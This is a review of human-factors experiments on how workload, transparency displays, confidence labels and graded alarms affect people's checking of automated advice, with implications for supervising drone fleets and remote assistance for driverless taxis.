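The best-known evidence that people miss automation's errors when they have other work to do predates the vehicle experiments by thirty years. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh reported two experiments with 40 people, who used a simple flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. In the first experiment, participants steered by hand and managed fuel while automation monitored the engine gauges for malfunctions. Participants were supposed to notice and correct any malfunction the automation missed.

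The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every 10 minutes for others. Participants with constant reliability caught about 33% of the malfunctions that the automation missed, compared with about 82% for those with changing reliability. In the second experiment, participants only monitored the gauges. They caught the missed malfunctions very efficiently, and changing reliability no longer made a difference.

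People could therefore detect the failures when they had time to look. But the other tasks do not fully explain the result, because participants whose automation varied in reliability also had to steer and manage fuel, and they caught most of the failures. The changes in reliability seem to have kept them looking at the gauges. Moray's objection still applies to the word "complacency" in the paper's title, since someone who is steering and managing fuel has good reason to look at automated gauges less often.

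A real failure may happen only once. In Molloy and Parasuraman's (1996) *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure*, the automation failed once in a 30-minute session. Participants doing all three tasks were worse at detecting this failure than at detecting malfunctions when they monitored the engine without automation. They were more likely to notice the failure if it came in the first 10 minutes than in the last 10. Participants who only monitored the engine did equally well in both periods.

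These experiments tested monitoring, in which nothing prompts the operator to look. In the vehicle task, the operator must answer every recommendation and so knows when there is something to check. A second task may therefore do less harm there than in the cockpit simulation, though nobody has directly compared the two.

Automation can also give a busy person more time to notice things. Dixon, Wickens and Chang (2005), in *Mission control of multiple unmanned aerial vehicles*, had 36 licensed pilots fly one or two simulated aircraft while searching for targets and monitoring the aircraft's systems. Some pilots had an autopilot, some had audible alerts, and some had neither. Both aids improved overall performance by reducing interference between tasks. The alerts helped with monitoring and completing the mission, and the autopilot also helped pilots find targets.

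The automation in that experiment was reliable and reduced the pilot's work. An autopilot does the steering, and an audible alert saves the pilot from looking at a gauge. A display of the software's reasoning may shorten a check, but the operator still has to look at the display, which takes time from anything else on the screen.

### Three ways a second task can weaken a check

A second task can leave operators less time to verify advice. It can also make them process what they see less thoroughly, for instance because they are still thinking about the radio call when they look at the graph. Or they may decide the other task matters more and put their effort there. Any of these could explain the lower accuracy in the 2023 experiment, and each calls for a different remedy. If operators lack time, someone else could take over the radio. If they look at the two figures without comparing them,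 it might help to put the figures side by side. If they are choosing to put the radio first, the organisation may need to say which task has priority.

Decision times cannot show whether a second task makes participants check the advice less, more or the same amount. Suppose a participant takes 12 seconds to choose a vehicle with no other task, and 15 seconds with a second task that takes up five of those seconds. The decision takes three seconds longer, but the time spent on the vehicles falls from 12 seconds to 10. The longer decisions in the 2023 experiment are therefore compatible with all three possibilities.

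The next table lists what a researcher would expect to see if only one of the three were at work. "Less time" means that the operator has to spend some seconds on the second task, as when they must answer a call immediately.

| Measurement | Less time | Less thorough processing | Deliberate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent looking at the mission | Falls | Stays about the same | Falls |
| Figures looked at on both map and graph | Fewer | About as many | Fewer, especially where a check gains little |
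| Errors missed after looking at both figures | Few | Many | Few |
| Effect of paying more for correct vehicle choices | Small | Small | More checking |

An eye tracker could supply the data for the first three rows. For example, it would show whether a participant who missed the four-minute slip had looked at both the 14 on the map and the 10 on the graph. Hiding each item until the participant uncovers it, which Tatasciore and colleagues also suggest, gives a clearer record of what participants chose to inspect. But uncovering items makes each look take more effort, so it may reduce the checking that the researcher wants to measure.

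A researcher could also vary the second task. One version might blank out the mission for five seconds, which would take time but require no thought. Another might have participants remember a string of digits while the mission stayed in view. If the blank screen did as much harm as an ordinary second task, lack of time would be the likely cause. If remembering the digits did the harm, the likely cause would be less thorough processing. The vehicle experiments have not included this comparison.

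Work on fault diagnosis suggests that more than one of these things happens. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch reported two experiments in which people supervised a simulated technical system with help from an automated aid. In the first, participants also had a secondary task. The aid improved performance on both tasks and lowered workload compared with working by hand, by amounts that depended on how much of the work it did. But participants also showed signs of complacency with every aid.

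They described three ways in which people came to follow a wrong diagnosis. Some did not view all the information they needed. Others looked at information that contradicted the aid but seem not to have taken it in. A third group noticed the contradiction and discounted it. An eye tracker would separate the first group from the other two, but researchers would have to ask participants what they had seen to tell the second from the third. More time to look would not help people who discount the evidence.

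Busy people may also deliberately depend more on automation. Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, drew this conclusion after combining results from 20 studies and finding that the automation's reliability affected performance more strongly when workload was high. On average, people performed worse with automation that was less than about 70% reliable than with none.

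The expected value of checking implies that this kind of dependence could be sensible, but the studies could not show whether people chose it or had no time to do otherwise. If operators do deliberately limit their checks, a cue about what to check should help them. This may be why graded alarms have helped people who had a second task.

### People who can use the extra information and people who can't

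Even without a second task, some people seem unable to use a fuller display. In a version of the vehicle task reported in *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025), participants received advice with no, medium or high transparency. Transparency helped participants with higher attention control use the advice more accurately, but did not help those with lower attention control. Attention control is the ability to stay focused on what matters for the task and disengage from what does not.

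This may partly explain why some people in the 2024 experiment were much better than others at rejecting wrong advice. It also means that an average gain may not match any individual's gain. For example, if half the participants gain 0.6 in sensitivity from the fuller display and the other half gain nothing, the average gain is 0.3.

People with good attention control might have enough attention to use the graph when choosing a vehicle is their only task, but too little when they also have to attend to the radio. That would explain why the gain in the 2023 experiment appeared only without a second task. Testing this hypothesis would require measuring attention control in an experiment with and without a second task.

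The result comes from comparing people who already differed, so better attention control may not be what made the display useful. People who score well on such tests may also understand the training sooner or try harder. The paper suggests the finding could matter for selecting and training operators as well as for designing displays. Using it for selection would require evidence from operators, who have already passed other tests and probably differ from each other less than undergraduates do.

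The effect of multitasking ability, a related quality, is harder to predict. People who are good at multitasking may gain little from automation because they can manage without it, or they may gain more than others because they can do their own work and still notice when the automation goes wrong. *How Multi-Tasking Ability Impacts Performance, Workload, Situation Awareness, Stress and Trust* (2026) examines whether this ability changes the benefits and drawbacks of supervising imperfect automation in a simulated air traffic task. Greenwell-Barnden's doctoral thesis at the University of Western Australia, *Less is More*, examines the same question for automation that does only a small part of the work.

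### Army aviators with four tasks at once

Most participants in the vehicle experiments were students. In November 2025, the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory completed two reports on trained aviators doing four tasks at once. Both used the laboratory's version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a computer simulation of cockpit work similar to the one in the 1993 experiments. Its tasks include keeping a marker on target, managing resources and monitoring the state of a system.

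In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues studied automation that took over tasks based on an estimate of the pilot's workload. Twenty-four aviators each completed four sessions, two with a transparent display that showed the automation's state and its reasons, and two with an opaque display that did not. The researchers also varied whether the pilot chose to hand over a task or the system forced the handover.

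Transparency increased workload, contrary to expectation. With the transparent display, the aviators also divided their effort between the tasks less efficiently and monitored the system less well than with the opaque one. They understood the situation less well too, and were worse at anticipating what would happen next. Trust depended mainly on the handover. When aviators had a choice about it, they trusted the automation more and spent less effort watching a task that it was already doing. Transparency alone did not reliably raise trust (p = .098).

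An opaque display with voluntary handover gave the best results overall, and a transparent display with forced handover gave the worst. Vogl and colleagues therefore recommend opaque displays by default, with transparency available on demand or in selected phases of a flight. The effects were large by the usual standards of psychology, but experiments with only 24 people tend to overestimate the effects they detect.

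The second report, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), examined when aviators use automation at all. It tested 17 active-duty aviators with automation that was either 70% or 90% reliable. The aviators could turn it on for any of the four tasks, on their own initiative or when the system prompted them.

Aviators were more likely to follow a prompt when their workload was higher. Those who used the automation more also performed better, with task scores rising by about one point for every additional 10% of the time it was on. But using it more did not reduce the workload they reported. Perhaps they put the time they saved into the remaining tasks, or supervising the automation took as much effort as it saved.

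Aviators' tendency to follow prompts more often when busy resembles the stronger tendency to agree in the 2023 vehicle experiment. But an aviator who follows a prompt is handing over a task, which may be the right decision even if the automation makes some mistakes. Ranes and colleagues do not treat this as an error. They suggest that prompts should respond to workload but leave the decision to the operator, partly because aviators who turned the automation on unprompted tended to rely on it for longer.

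The aviators' stated trust in the automation did not predict how much they used it, although a sample of 17 could easily miss a modest relationship. The higher trust ratings in the 2023 experiment therefore may not explain why participants agreed more often. Findings from other studies are mixed on whether workload raises or lowers trust. Pearson (2016) had 126 people choose the safest route for a military convoy when an automated tool and a human adviser gave conflicting advice, and trust in the tool fell as workload rose. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, however, cites evidence that trust rises as a task becomes more difficult.

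### Why transparency raised workload for the aviators

In the vehicle task, the fuller display has lowered reported workload or left it unchanged. One likely reason for the difference is that the bar graphs save participants a calculation, whereas an aviator can keep a marker on target without knowing why the automation has taken over the fuel. The explanation gives the aviator more to read while three other tasks need attention.

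The format of the explanation may matter too. Gegoff and colleagues attributed the faster decisions and lower workload in their 2023 experiment to their icons and graphs. They noted that many earlier studies had used text to explain the automation's reasoning, which takes longer to read. An operator who looks away to answer the radio can also find a symbol on a graph again more easily than a place in a paragraph. If this is right, replacing text with graphics should help most when there is a second task, but the experiment had only one task.

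Differences between the participants are harder to assess. The aviators had far more experience of dividing their attention than the students, so the transparent display should have been less of a burden for them. But experienced pilots already have a routine for scanning their instruments, which a new display may disrupt. Practice with the display could remove some of the burden. In the second 2025 vehicle experiment, the fuller display helped only after participants had completed the first block of missions.

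Showing the reasoning on demand, as the Army recommends, would avoid some of the extra reading, but it depends on operators asking for it at the right moments. In the 2025 vehicle experiments, being able to choose the fuller display did not help students judge the advice better. The students had only one task, so an unnecessary look took nothing away from other work. With a second task, choosing would save more time, but the operator would have less attention for deciding when to look.

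## Telling operators how confident the automation is

An operator who is busy with the radio may not have the attention to work out which recommendations to check. A short message about the software's confidence could make that choice easier. The operator can use the message to decide which advice to verify, looking more closely when confidence is low. The operator can also use it instead of verifying, and accept high-confidence advice or reject low-confidence advice without looking at the map. Someone who checks only the low-confidence advice is doing both, because they accept the rest unchecked.

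The confidence message is a useful signal if low-confidence advice is wrong more often than other advice. Rejecting low-confidence advice without checking it is harder to justify. When there are two options and mistakes are equally harmful, rejecting the advice is better than accepting it only if it is wrong more than half the time.

### Confidence labels in the vehicle task

In their 2024 experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues gave confidence information to 67 participants, and the other 64 worked without it. A line next to each recommendation described the Recommender as either "highly" or "somewhat" confident. Participants learned in training that these words meant 90% and 60%, and the figures were accurate. Each block of 100 missions contained:

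| Label | Advice right | Advice wrong | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly confident | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| Somewhat confident | 30 | 20 | 60% |

The researchers hoped that the labels and the fuller display would reinforce each other, with the labels prompting closer checks and the fuller display making errors easier to find.

The labels brought no overall gain. Participants with labels had a hit rate of .89 and a correct rejection rate of .72, compared with .88 and .73 for those without. Sensitivity was almost identical, and decision time, workload, trust and usability did not differ reliably. The labels also did not make the fuller display more helpful. In the comparison of the two groups, the closest result to an interaction was in hit rates (p = .05), but the fuller display raised hits less with labels (from .87 to .91) than without them (from .85 to .91).

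Participants did use the labels, though, as their decisions changed from one mission to the next.

| | Somewhat confident | Highly confident |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | .87 | .91 |
| Correct rejection rate | .74 | .64 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Time for a correct decision | 12.0 seconds | 10.3 seconds |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |

Every difference in this table is statistically reliable except the one in sensitivity. When the Recommender was highly confident, people accepted more of its advice, both right and wrong, as they would if their bias had shifted. With a d′ of 1.87 and a c of −0.23, the signal detection formulas give a hit rate of .88 and a correct rejection rate of .76. Changing only c, to −0.53, gives rates of .93 and .66. The observed rates changed by about the same amounts.

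If the "somewhat confident" label had led to better checking, sensitivity should have been higher on those missions. The longer decision times do not clearly show that people checked more, because the researchers timed only correct decisions. Correct rejections made up about 36% of the timed decisions on somewhat confident missions and 7% on highly confident ones. If it takes three seconds longer to reject a plan correctly than to accept one, the higher share of rejections alone accounts for about half of the extra 1.7 seconds.

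The figures for wrong advice given with high confidence are also imprecise. Each block had only five such recommendations, so one more missed error lowered a person's correct rejection rate for that block by 20 percentage points. The adjustment for perfect scores also gives someone who rejects all five a false alarm rate of .10 instead of zero, compared with .025 for someone who rejects all 20 in the other category. This makes d′ about 0.7 lower for the person who rejects all five, although both performed perfectly. A real difference in sensitivity between the two kinds of mission could therefore have gone undetected.

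### Why the labels had little to offer

If both mistakes are equally harmful, the best response bias for people with these sensitivities is about −0.22 when 60% of the advice is right and about −1.22 when 90% is right. Participants averaged −0.23 and −0.53, so they handled the uncertain advice almost ideally but were too reluctant to accept the confident advice. When the automation was highly confident, they chose correctly on about 88% of missions, but they would have scored 90% by accepting every recommendation. Their caution would have been worthwhile only if accepting wrong advice was more than about 1.3 times as harmful as rejecting right advice.

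Even ideal use of the labels would not have improved accuracy much. A person with a d′ of 1.98 and the best possible cut-off would choose correctly on about 87.1% of missions without labels and 88.7% with them. A comparison of two groups of about 65 people could easily miss a difference that small.

Tatasciore and colleagues give a different reason for the lack of an overall effect. Each label appeared on half of the recommendations, so greater reliance on one half roughly cancelled out lower reliance on the other. They suggest making the "somewhat confident" label rare in another experiment, which could change average bias, decision time and workload.

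### Advice that was usually wrong

Confidence information helped pilots in a study of aircraft icing. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, using a neural-network decision aid to detect and handle icing. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half saw continually updated information about its confidence. Pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work.

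According to Tatasciore and colleagues, the aid was right 89% of the time when it showed high confidence and 25% of the time when it showed low confidence. Many pilots reported that they always disagreed with low-confidence advice. The next table shows how often an operator with two options would be right without checking anything.

| Reliability of the advice | Right if the operator accepts | Right if the operator rejects |
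|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 10% |
| 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 25% | 25% | 75% |

When the advice is right only 25% of the time, doing the opposite works well, although one in four of the rejected recommendations is right. At 60%, doing the opposite gives 20 fewer correct choices per 100 than following the advice, so it makes sense only if accepting wrong advice is more than 1.5 times as harmful as rejecting right advice.

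The number of options matters too. If a mission had four possible vehicles instead of two, an operator who rejected advice that was 25% reliable would have to pick one of the other three, and a random pick would be right only 25% of the time.

In the vehicle task, advice under both labels was right more often than not, so an operator who never verified should have accepted everything and would have been right 75% of the time, with or without labels. The labels could help only operators who did some checking, by guiding what they checked and how readily they accepted the advice. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots could do better than the aid just by reading its confidence. This may be why the two experiments had different results, though the pilots and students also differed in experience, and a display that changes during an approach can prompt a pilot to reconsider.

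Other experiments found no benefit from displaying confidence. Tatasciore and colleagues cite two by Bartlett and McCarley (2017, 2019), in which people judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots. An aid displayed its certainty as a rating of signal strength, a percentage or a likelihood ratio such as 39:1, but none of these formats improved how people used the aid. In *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, a Clemson University doctoral thesis by Price (2012), people chose prescription drug insurance plans with the help of decision software. Some displays used a face to show the software's confidence. Neither trust nor performance differed between people with and without a confidence display, and Price doubted whether people were using the confidence information at all. She recommended comparing any such display with no display before putting it into service.

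### Graded alarms

An ordinary alarm is either on or off. A graded alarm, which researchers call a likelihood alarm, has at least two warning levels, such as amber for a possible problem and red for a probable one. Like a confidence label, the colour indicates how far to trust the message.

In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) tested the idea with 60 people in a simulated chemical plant. Every eight seconds, an alarm system classified a container as acceptable or faulty, and the participant decided whether to repair it. Participants also had to work out, without automated help, how much of each chemical to order. Half had an ordinary alarm and half had a graded one. Both systems gave the same total number of alerts, but the graded one divided them into 52 amber warnings and 16 red alarms per 100 containers. Fourteen of the 16 red alarms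 were correct.

Some participants could check an alert by opening a picture of the container and counting coloured marks, but this took time away from the orders. The table shows how participants responded to each kind of alert.

| | Ordinary alarm | Amber warning | Red alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired, when checking was impossible | about 70% | 31% | 99% |
| Checked, when checking was possible | 92% | 92% | 37% |
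| Repaired without a check, when checking was possible | 1% | 1% | 63% |

When participants could not check alerts, those with graded alarms made fewer wrong decisions about the containers than those with ordinary alarms, so the grades worked as a substitute for checking. When participants could check, they used the grades to decide what to check. Those with graded alarms checked about 54 alerts per 100 containers, compared with about 63 for those with ordinary alarms, and completed more orders, but the two groups were equally accurate.

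According to the paper's summary, checking reduced the number of correct orders with ordinary alarms but not with graded ones. That difference was not statistically significant (F = 0.35), so the graded alarms helped the second task about as much whether or not people could check.

### Does a second task make confidence more useful?

Tatasciore and colleagues noticed that the participants who benefited from graded alarms had a second task, while their own participants did not. They suggested that this might explain the different results. They hypothesized that a second task makes people feel they have less time to verify advice, so they depend more on confidence cues, which then make their decisions more accurate. They add that a fuller display might be particularly useful in this situation because it would make the remaining checks quicker.

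The rates from the 2024 experiment suggest how labels could help an operator who has time to check only half of the missions and accepts the advice on the rest. Without labels, the operator would be right about 84% of the time on the missions they check and 75% on the others, or 80% overall. With labels, they could check only the somewhat confident missions, where participants were right about 82% of the time, and accept the highly confident advice, which was right 90% of the time, for 86% overall. This gain of six percentage points is about four times what someone with time to check everything could gain from the labels. The estimate assumes that the second task does not make the checks less accurate, which the 2023 experiment with a second task gives some reason to doubt.

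The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals* (Bustamante and Bliss, 2005), which varied both workload and alarm type. Thirty students did a tracking task and a resource-management task while a second screen, at a right angle to the first, warned of engine trouble. They could ignore an alarm or respond by pressing a key to see the engine's temperature and pressure, so responding meant verifying. In busy periods they tracked by hand and dealt with pump failures, and in quiet periods an autopilot did the tracking.

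Of every 100 alarms, 18 were true. The graded system put 16 in its upper category, 14 of them true, and 84 in its lower category, four of them true. Participants responded to 80% of true alarms and 27% of false alarms with the graded system, compared with 56% and 54% with the ordinary one. The graded system's advantage for true alarms was significantly larger in the busy periods.

People also checked less when they were busy. They responded to 40% of all alarms in the busy periods and 51% in the quiet ones, which supports the first step of the hypothesis. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports related results from four experiments with 256 people. When people had no way to check alarms and most were false, they ignored many of them. Being able to check greatly reduced this problem, however much effort a check took,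 but the improvement depended on the workload from other tasks. People may have checked less because they lacked time, but neither study shows this. They may also have decided that the other tasks were worth more, or failed to notice some alarms on the second screen.

The evidence that busy people depend more on confidence cues is weaker. Bustamante and Bliss's result fits this idea, but the grades also changed how noticeable the alarms were. Alarms in the upper category had a red circle, the word "DANGER" and a higher-pitched tone, while all others had a yellow circle and the word "WARNING". A person absorbed in tracking might respond to the more striking alarm without thinking about its likelihood. Bustamante and Bliss cite earlier work in which likelihood mattered more than apparent urgency, but their own experiment did not separate the two. Wiczorek and Manzey's participants clearly depended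 on the grades, but all of them had a second task, so the results cannot show whether they would have depended on the grades less without it.

In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey provide evidence against the hypothesis that people turn to confidence cues because checking is too demanding. In two studies with several concurrent tasks, graded alarms brought no benefit over ordinary ones when the researchers made checking more demanding. If the hypothesis were right, this change should have made the grades more useful. The demands of checking may have been too low to change what people did, or so high that even the best alarms were not worth checking.

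The last step, from depending on the labels to being more accurate, is the weakest. In the vehicle task, people depended on the labels but became no more accurate. In the chemical plant, graded alarms did not improve decisions about the containers when people could check, even with a second task. The alarms helped with the orders instead, so a confidence label may also be useful mainly because it saves time for other work.

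A cue can also draw attention away from something else that needs it. Devlin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of uncertainty communication with varied automation reliability*, had 271 naval aviation trainees supervise several unmanned aircraft for 42 minutes, using three automated systems of different reliability. Halfway through, a message warned them that the least reliable system might falter. Their performance then improved with that system but worsened with one of the others, and did not improve overall. All the trainees received the warning at the same point, so practice or fatigue may explain part of the change. They also received only one warning, whereas a confidence label comes with each recommendation.

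### Why alarms may differ from recommendations

The graded alarms may have helped because they were more informative than the vehicle labels, whether or not people had a second task. In Bustamante and Bliss's experiment, upper-category alarms were true 88% of the time and lower-category alarms 5% of the time, so people could do well by responding only to the upper category. With vehicle labels that meant 90% and 60% reliability, accepting only the highly confident advice would have been a mistake.

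Used alone, the vehicle labels distinguish right advice from wrong with a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1, well below the 2.0 that participants achieved without labels. Bustamante and Bliss's grades distinguish true alarms from false ones with a d′ of about 2.7, so people had good reason to depend on the grades even when not busy.

Alarms also differ from recommendations in the task they give the operator. An alarm draws attention to something the operator was not looking at, and the operator can ignore it and carry on working. A recommendation concerns a decision the operator has to make anyway. Grading alarms by confidence can therefore save a whole interruption, while a confidence label on a recommendation saves at most the time needed to check it.

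Günzler and Manzey describe evidence that people tolerate a little uncertainty when they comply with an alarm, but not when they go against it. If operators treat recommendations the same way, they will skip some checks of advice labeled "highly confident", but they will usually check advice labeled "somewhat confident" rather than reject it immediately. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots do not fit this pattern. They routinely rejected low-confidence advice, perhaps because it was so often wrong.

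Wrong recommendations may do more damage than wrong alarms. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, an earlier icing experiment, 27 pilots flew approaches with no aid, a status display or a command display. Broadly, a status display describes the situation and a command display shows the pilot what to do about it. Accurate information from either display helped, but inaccurate information made pilots perform worse than those without an aid, particularly with the command display. An alarm is more like a status display and the Recommender more like a command display, so findings about graded alarms may underestimate the harm from a confident but wrong recommendation.

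### A direct test

Tatasciore and colleagues proposed the hypothesis in 2024, but no published experiment appears to have tested it in the vehicle task since. Their 2025 experiments let participants choose how much of the Recommender's reasoning to see. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), from the same university, covers transparency and feedback about trust calibration, not confidence labels.

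A direct test would have people do the vehicle task with and without a second task, and with and without labels. It would need to score the second task and record each check, for example by hiding the environmental factors until the participant uncovers them. If the hypothesis is right, adding the second task should reduce the number of checks and lead people with labels to spend a larger share of their checks on low-confidence missions. The labels should also increase sensitivity, or at least the number of correct choices, more with a second task than without one. If the labels improved only performance on the second task, the hypothesis would be wrong about accuracy, though the labels would still be worth having.

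A third group should see labels that mean a recommendation is 90% or 25% likely to be correct, to separate the effect of a second task from the effect of more informative labels. If 10 in every 13 recommendations were labelled "highly confident" and the other three "low confidence", overall reliability would stay at 75%. If these labels helped even people with no second task, while the 90% and 60% labels helped nobody, the earlier disagreement would probably be due to how informative the labels were. A fourth group could see the two labels assigned at random, to show whether reading an extra message itself impairs performance.

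The second task should have at least two levels of difficulty. The earlier calculation suggests that a label is worth most at an intermediate workload, so testing only a very demanding task could hide the labels' benefit.

### When the stated confidence is wrong

Confidence labels are calibrated if advice labeled "90% confident" is right 90% of the time, and likewise for every other level. The labels in the vehicle task were calibrated by design. Calibration alone does not make a label useful. Software that is right 75% of the time could label every recommendation "75% confident" and be perfectly calibrated, but the labels would not help the operator decide which recommendations to check.

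Badly calibrated confidence labels can still help operators decide what to check. Suppose the software states 99% confidence for half of its advice, which is right 90% of the time, and 95% for the other half, which is right 60% of the time. An operator who always checks the advice labeled 95% will be checking the less reliable half. But an operator who takes the labels literally will accept all the advice and be wrong on a quarter of the missions. The labels only need to rank the advice correctly if operators use them to decide what to check first, but the percentages must also be accurate if operators use them instead of checking.

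The most dangerous case is software that is confident because it has missed something. In the earlier example mission, missing a factor gave the wrong vehicle a larger apparent lead than miscalculating it did. If the software based its confidence on the size of the lead, the worse error would produce the more confident recommendation. The 2024 experiment did not include this problem, because the researchers assigned the labels at random among the right and wrong recommendations. But Tatasciore and colleagues warn that confidence information is a problem when the automation has missed information or has no access to it.

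The harm from overconfident labels depends on how the operator uses them. With calibrated labels and the rates from the experiment, a participant would accept about seven wrong recommendations per 100 missions. If all 25 wrong recommendations were labeled high confidence and the participant responded to the label as before, the number would rise to nine. An operator who checked only the somewhat confident advice would accept all 25, up from about 10.

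Operators may take a long time to notice that the confidence labels have become unreliable. Suppose "highly confident" advice is right 80% of the time instead of 90%. Over 50 such recommendations, an operator should expect 10 errors instead of five. Seeing 10 or more would be quite strong evidence that reliability had dropped, since it would happen only about 2% of the time at 90% reliability. But even at 80% reliability, the operator would see that many only slightly more than half of the time. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) argues that people have to keep adjusting their reliance as a system's performance changes. Participants in the vehicle task could do so because they had feedback after every mission. An operator who accepts all the confident advice unchecked and gets no feedback would not know how many errors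 there were.

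## What the evidence means for human oversight in practice

Requiring a person to approve every recommendation does not ensure that the wrong ones are reliably caught. The operator in the signal detection example rejects 73% of wrong advice. Given 100 recommendations from software that is right 75% of the time, that operator rejects about 18 of the 25 wrong ones and approves the other seven. The log records a human decision for all 100 but does not distinguish those seven approvals from the 68 approvals of correct recommendations.

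The review still helps, since about 91% of the recommendations the operator approves are right, compared with 75% before the review. But a manager who wants to know how well the operator catches errors needs the 73% figure. That figure can't be worked out from the number of decisions logged, because someone who pressed the accept button 100 times without looking would leave an equally complete log.

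### Why the figure applies only to the experiment

The 73% comes from students who had 25 seconds per mission, two vehicles to choose from, no other work and a map that was always correct. A trained crew might catch more errors because they know how the software tends to fail, or fewer because radio calls keep interrupting them. The students also differed so much that their average would be a poor guess for any one of them.

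The figure also changes as the software becomes more reliable, even if the operator's skill stays the same. As errors become rarer, an operator who wants to be right as often as possible should be more willing to agree with the software. The next table applies the signal detection formulas to an operator with a d′ of 1.95 who always uses the best cut-off, assuming both kinds of mistake are equally harmful.

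| Reliability | Wrong recommendations per 100 | Share of these the operator rejects | Wrong recommendations approved per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25 | 66% | 8.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 44% | 5.6 |
| 99% | 1 | 8% | 0.9 |

When the software is right 99% of the time, this ideal operator approves more than nine in ten of its errors, even though the operator is as skilled as before. Real operators probably don't adjust this far. In the vehicle task, participants were too reluctant to accept advice labelled "highly confident", so with very reliable software they might catch a larger share of the errors than the ideal operator would, but also overrule more good advice.

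### One pilot and several drones

US regulations ordinarily bar anyone from flying, commanding or acting as visual observer for more than one small civil drone at the same time (Rupprecht Law, *Section 107.35 Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft*). The rule limits the number of aircraft but does not mention the pilot's other tasks or the time they need to check anything.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can waive this limit. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2026) for Rhoman Aerospace, a Californian company, lifts only the one-aircraft rule. Another certificate (FAA, 2026) also waives the requirement to keep the aircraft in sight. A pilot who cannot see the drones has to notice trouble on a screen, so the quality of the display and the time to read it matter more.

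DroneXL (2026) reported in March that the FAA had approved one pilot to supervise four Skydio drones. The FAA's main concern was workload. Waivers for flights beyond the pilot's line of sight had historically assumed one pilot per drone. The announcement did not include the specific conditions, so it does not show what other work the pilot may do during a flight.

Ratios in such announcements also depend on what the company counts. Sunflower Labs, which makes security drones, obtained a waiver for one pilot to operate up to six at once. According to Design & Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver Allowing One Pilot to Fly Up to Six*, this is enough for at least 18 installed systems per pilot, because each drone flies for at most eight hours a day. The company could therefore report a ratio of one to six for drones in the air or one to 18 for installed systems, but neither shows how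 many decisions the pilot has to make in an hour.

In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a general rule for routine flights beyond visual line of sight. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the final version had been under White House review since 10 July. The legal deadline for issuing it was 7 December.

Under the proposal, a company could not assign a flight coordinator, who oversees the drones and intervenes if necessary, more aircraft than they can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions (Nilsson, 2025, *The BVLOS Rulemaking*). The proposal sets no fixed number of drones per person, and the FAA would judge plans to fly several drones case by case, according to its *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. The proposal also caps fleets, for example at 100 delivery drones under the simpler of two kinds of authorisation. The law firm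 Pillsbury describes this cap as a limit on the company, so it would not determine whether a company with 100 drones needs one coordinator or 20.

The phrase "safely manage" is broad enough to cover radio calls and time for verification, and the reference to emergencies helps because several drones may then need attention at once. But the summaries of the proposal include no minimum time for a decision and no limit on other duties. Whether the rule protects time for verification will therefore depend on how companies and the FAA assess what a coordinator can handle.

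The proposal would also move responsibility for safety from the individual pilot to the company. Under the current rule, eCFR's *§ 107.19 Remote pilot in command*, the pilot is directly responsible for the flight, and may have to answer for an error that the pilot had no time to catch because of how the company staffed the work. Making the company responsible should help, because it also decides how many drones each person supervises and what else they have to do.

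A recent experiment gives some idea of how such an assessment might work. In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six professional pilots supervised simulated building inspections with up to 15 drones, using a headset that displayed a miniature three-dimensional model of the site. The researchers tested what the pilots knew about the mission and its safety as the fleet grew. They concluded that pilots could supervise 5 to 10 drones while keeping track of the situation. With more, the pilots tended to wait for alerts and react to them.

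Six pilots are too few to set a limit on how many drones other pilots can supervise, and a different inspection or display would probably give a different range. The change in how the pilots worked is more informative than the range. A pilot who waits for alerts depends on the software to detect its own problems. If a drone misreads its surroundings and raises no alert, this pilot has little chance of noticing, whereas a pilot with five drones might have seen the error by looking around. A company that checks only whether pilots answered every alert would not find out that they had become less likely to notice such errors.

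The design also had to keep the pilot aware of the whole fleet. When a pilot selected one drone, early versions automatically centred, rotated and zoomed the model to follow it. Pilots said this made them lose track of the wider mission, so Xu and colleagues replaced it with a gentler movement. In the final version, the pilot can fly only one drone by hand at a time, while the others carry on, return home or hold position.

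### Cars that ask for help

With driverless taxis, the person usually advises the software. Waymo, which runs them in several US cities, says its remote staff answer questions sent by the car about unusual situations, while the software keeps control of the driving. Staff can therefore leave a car alone until it sends a question, but they depend on the software to detect when it needs help.

A power cut in San Francisco on a Saturday in December 2025 caused many Waymo cars to request human confirmation at once. Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation from a person. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dead signals that day. The surge in requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to congestion in some places.

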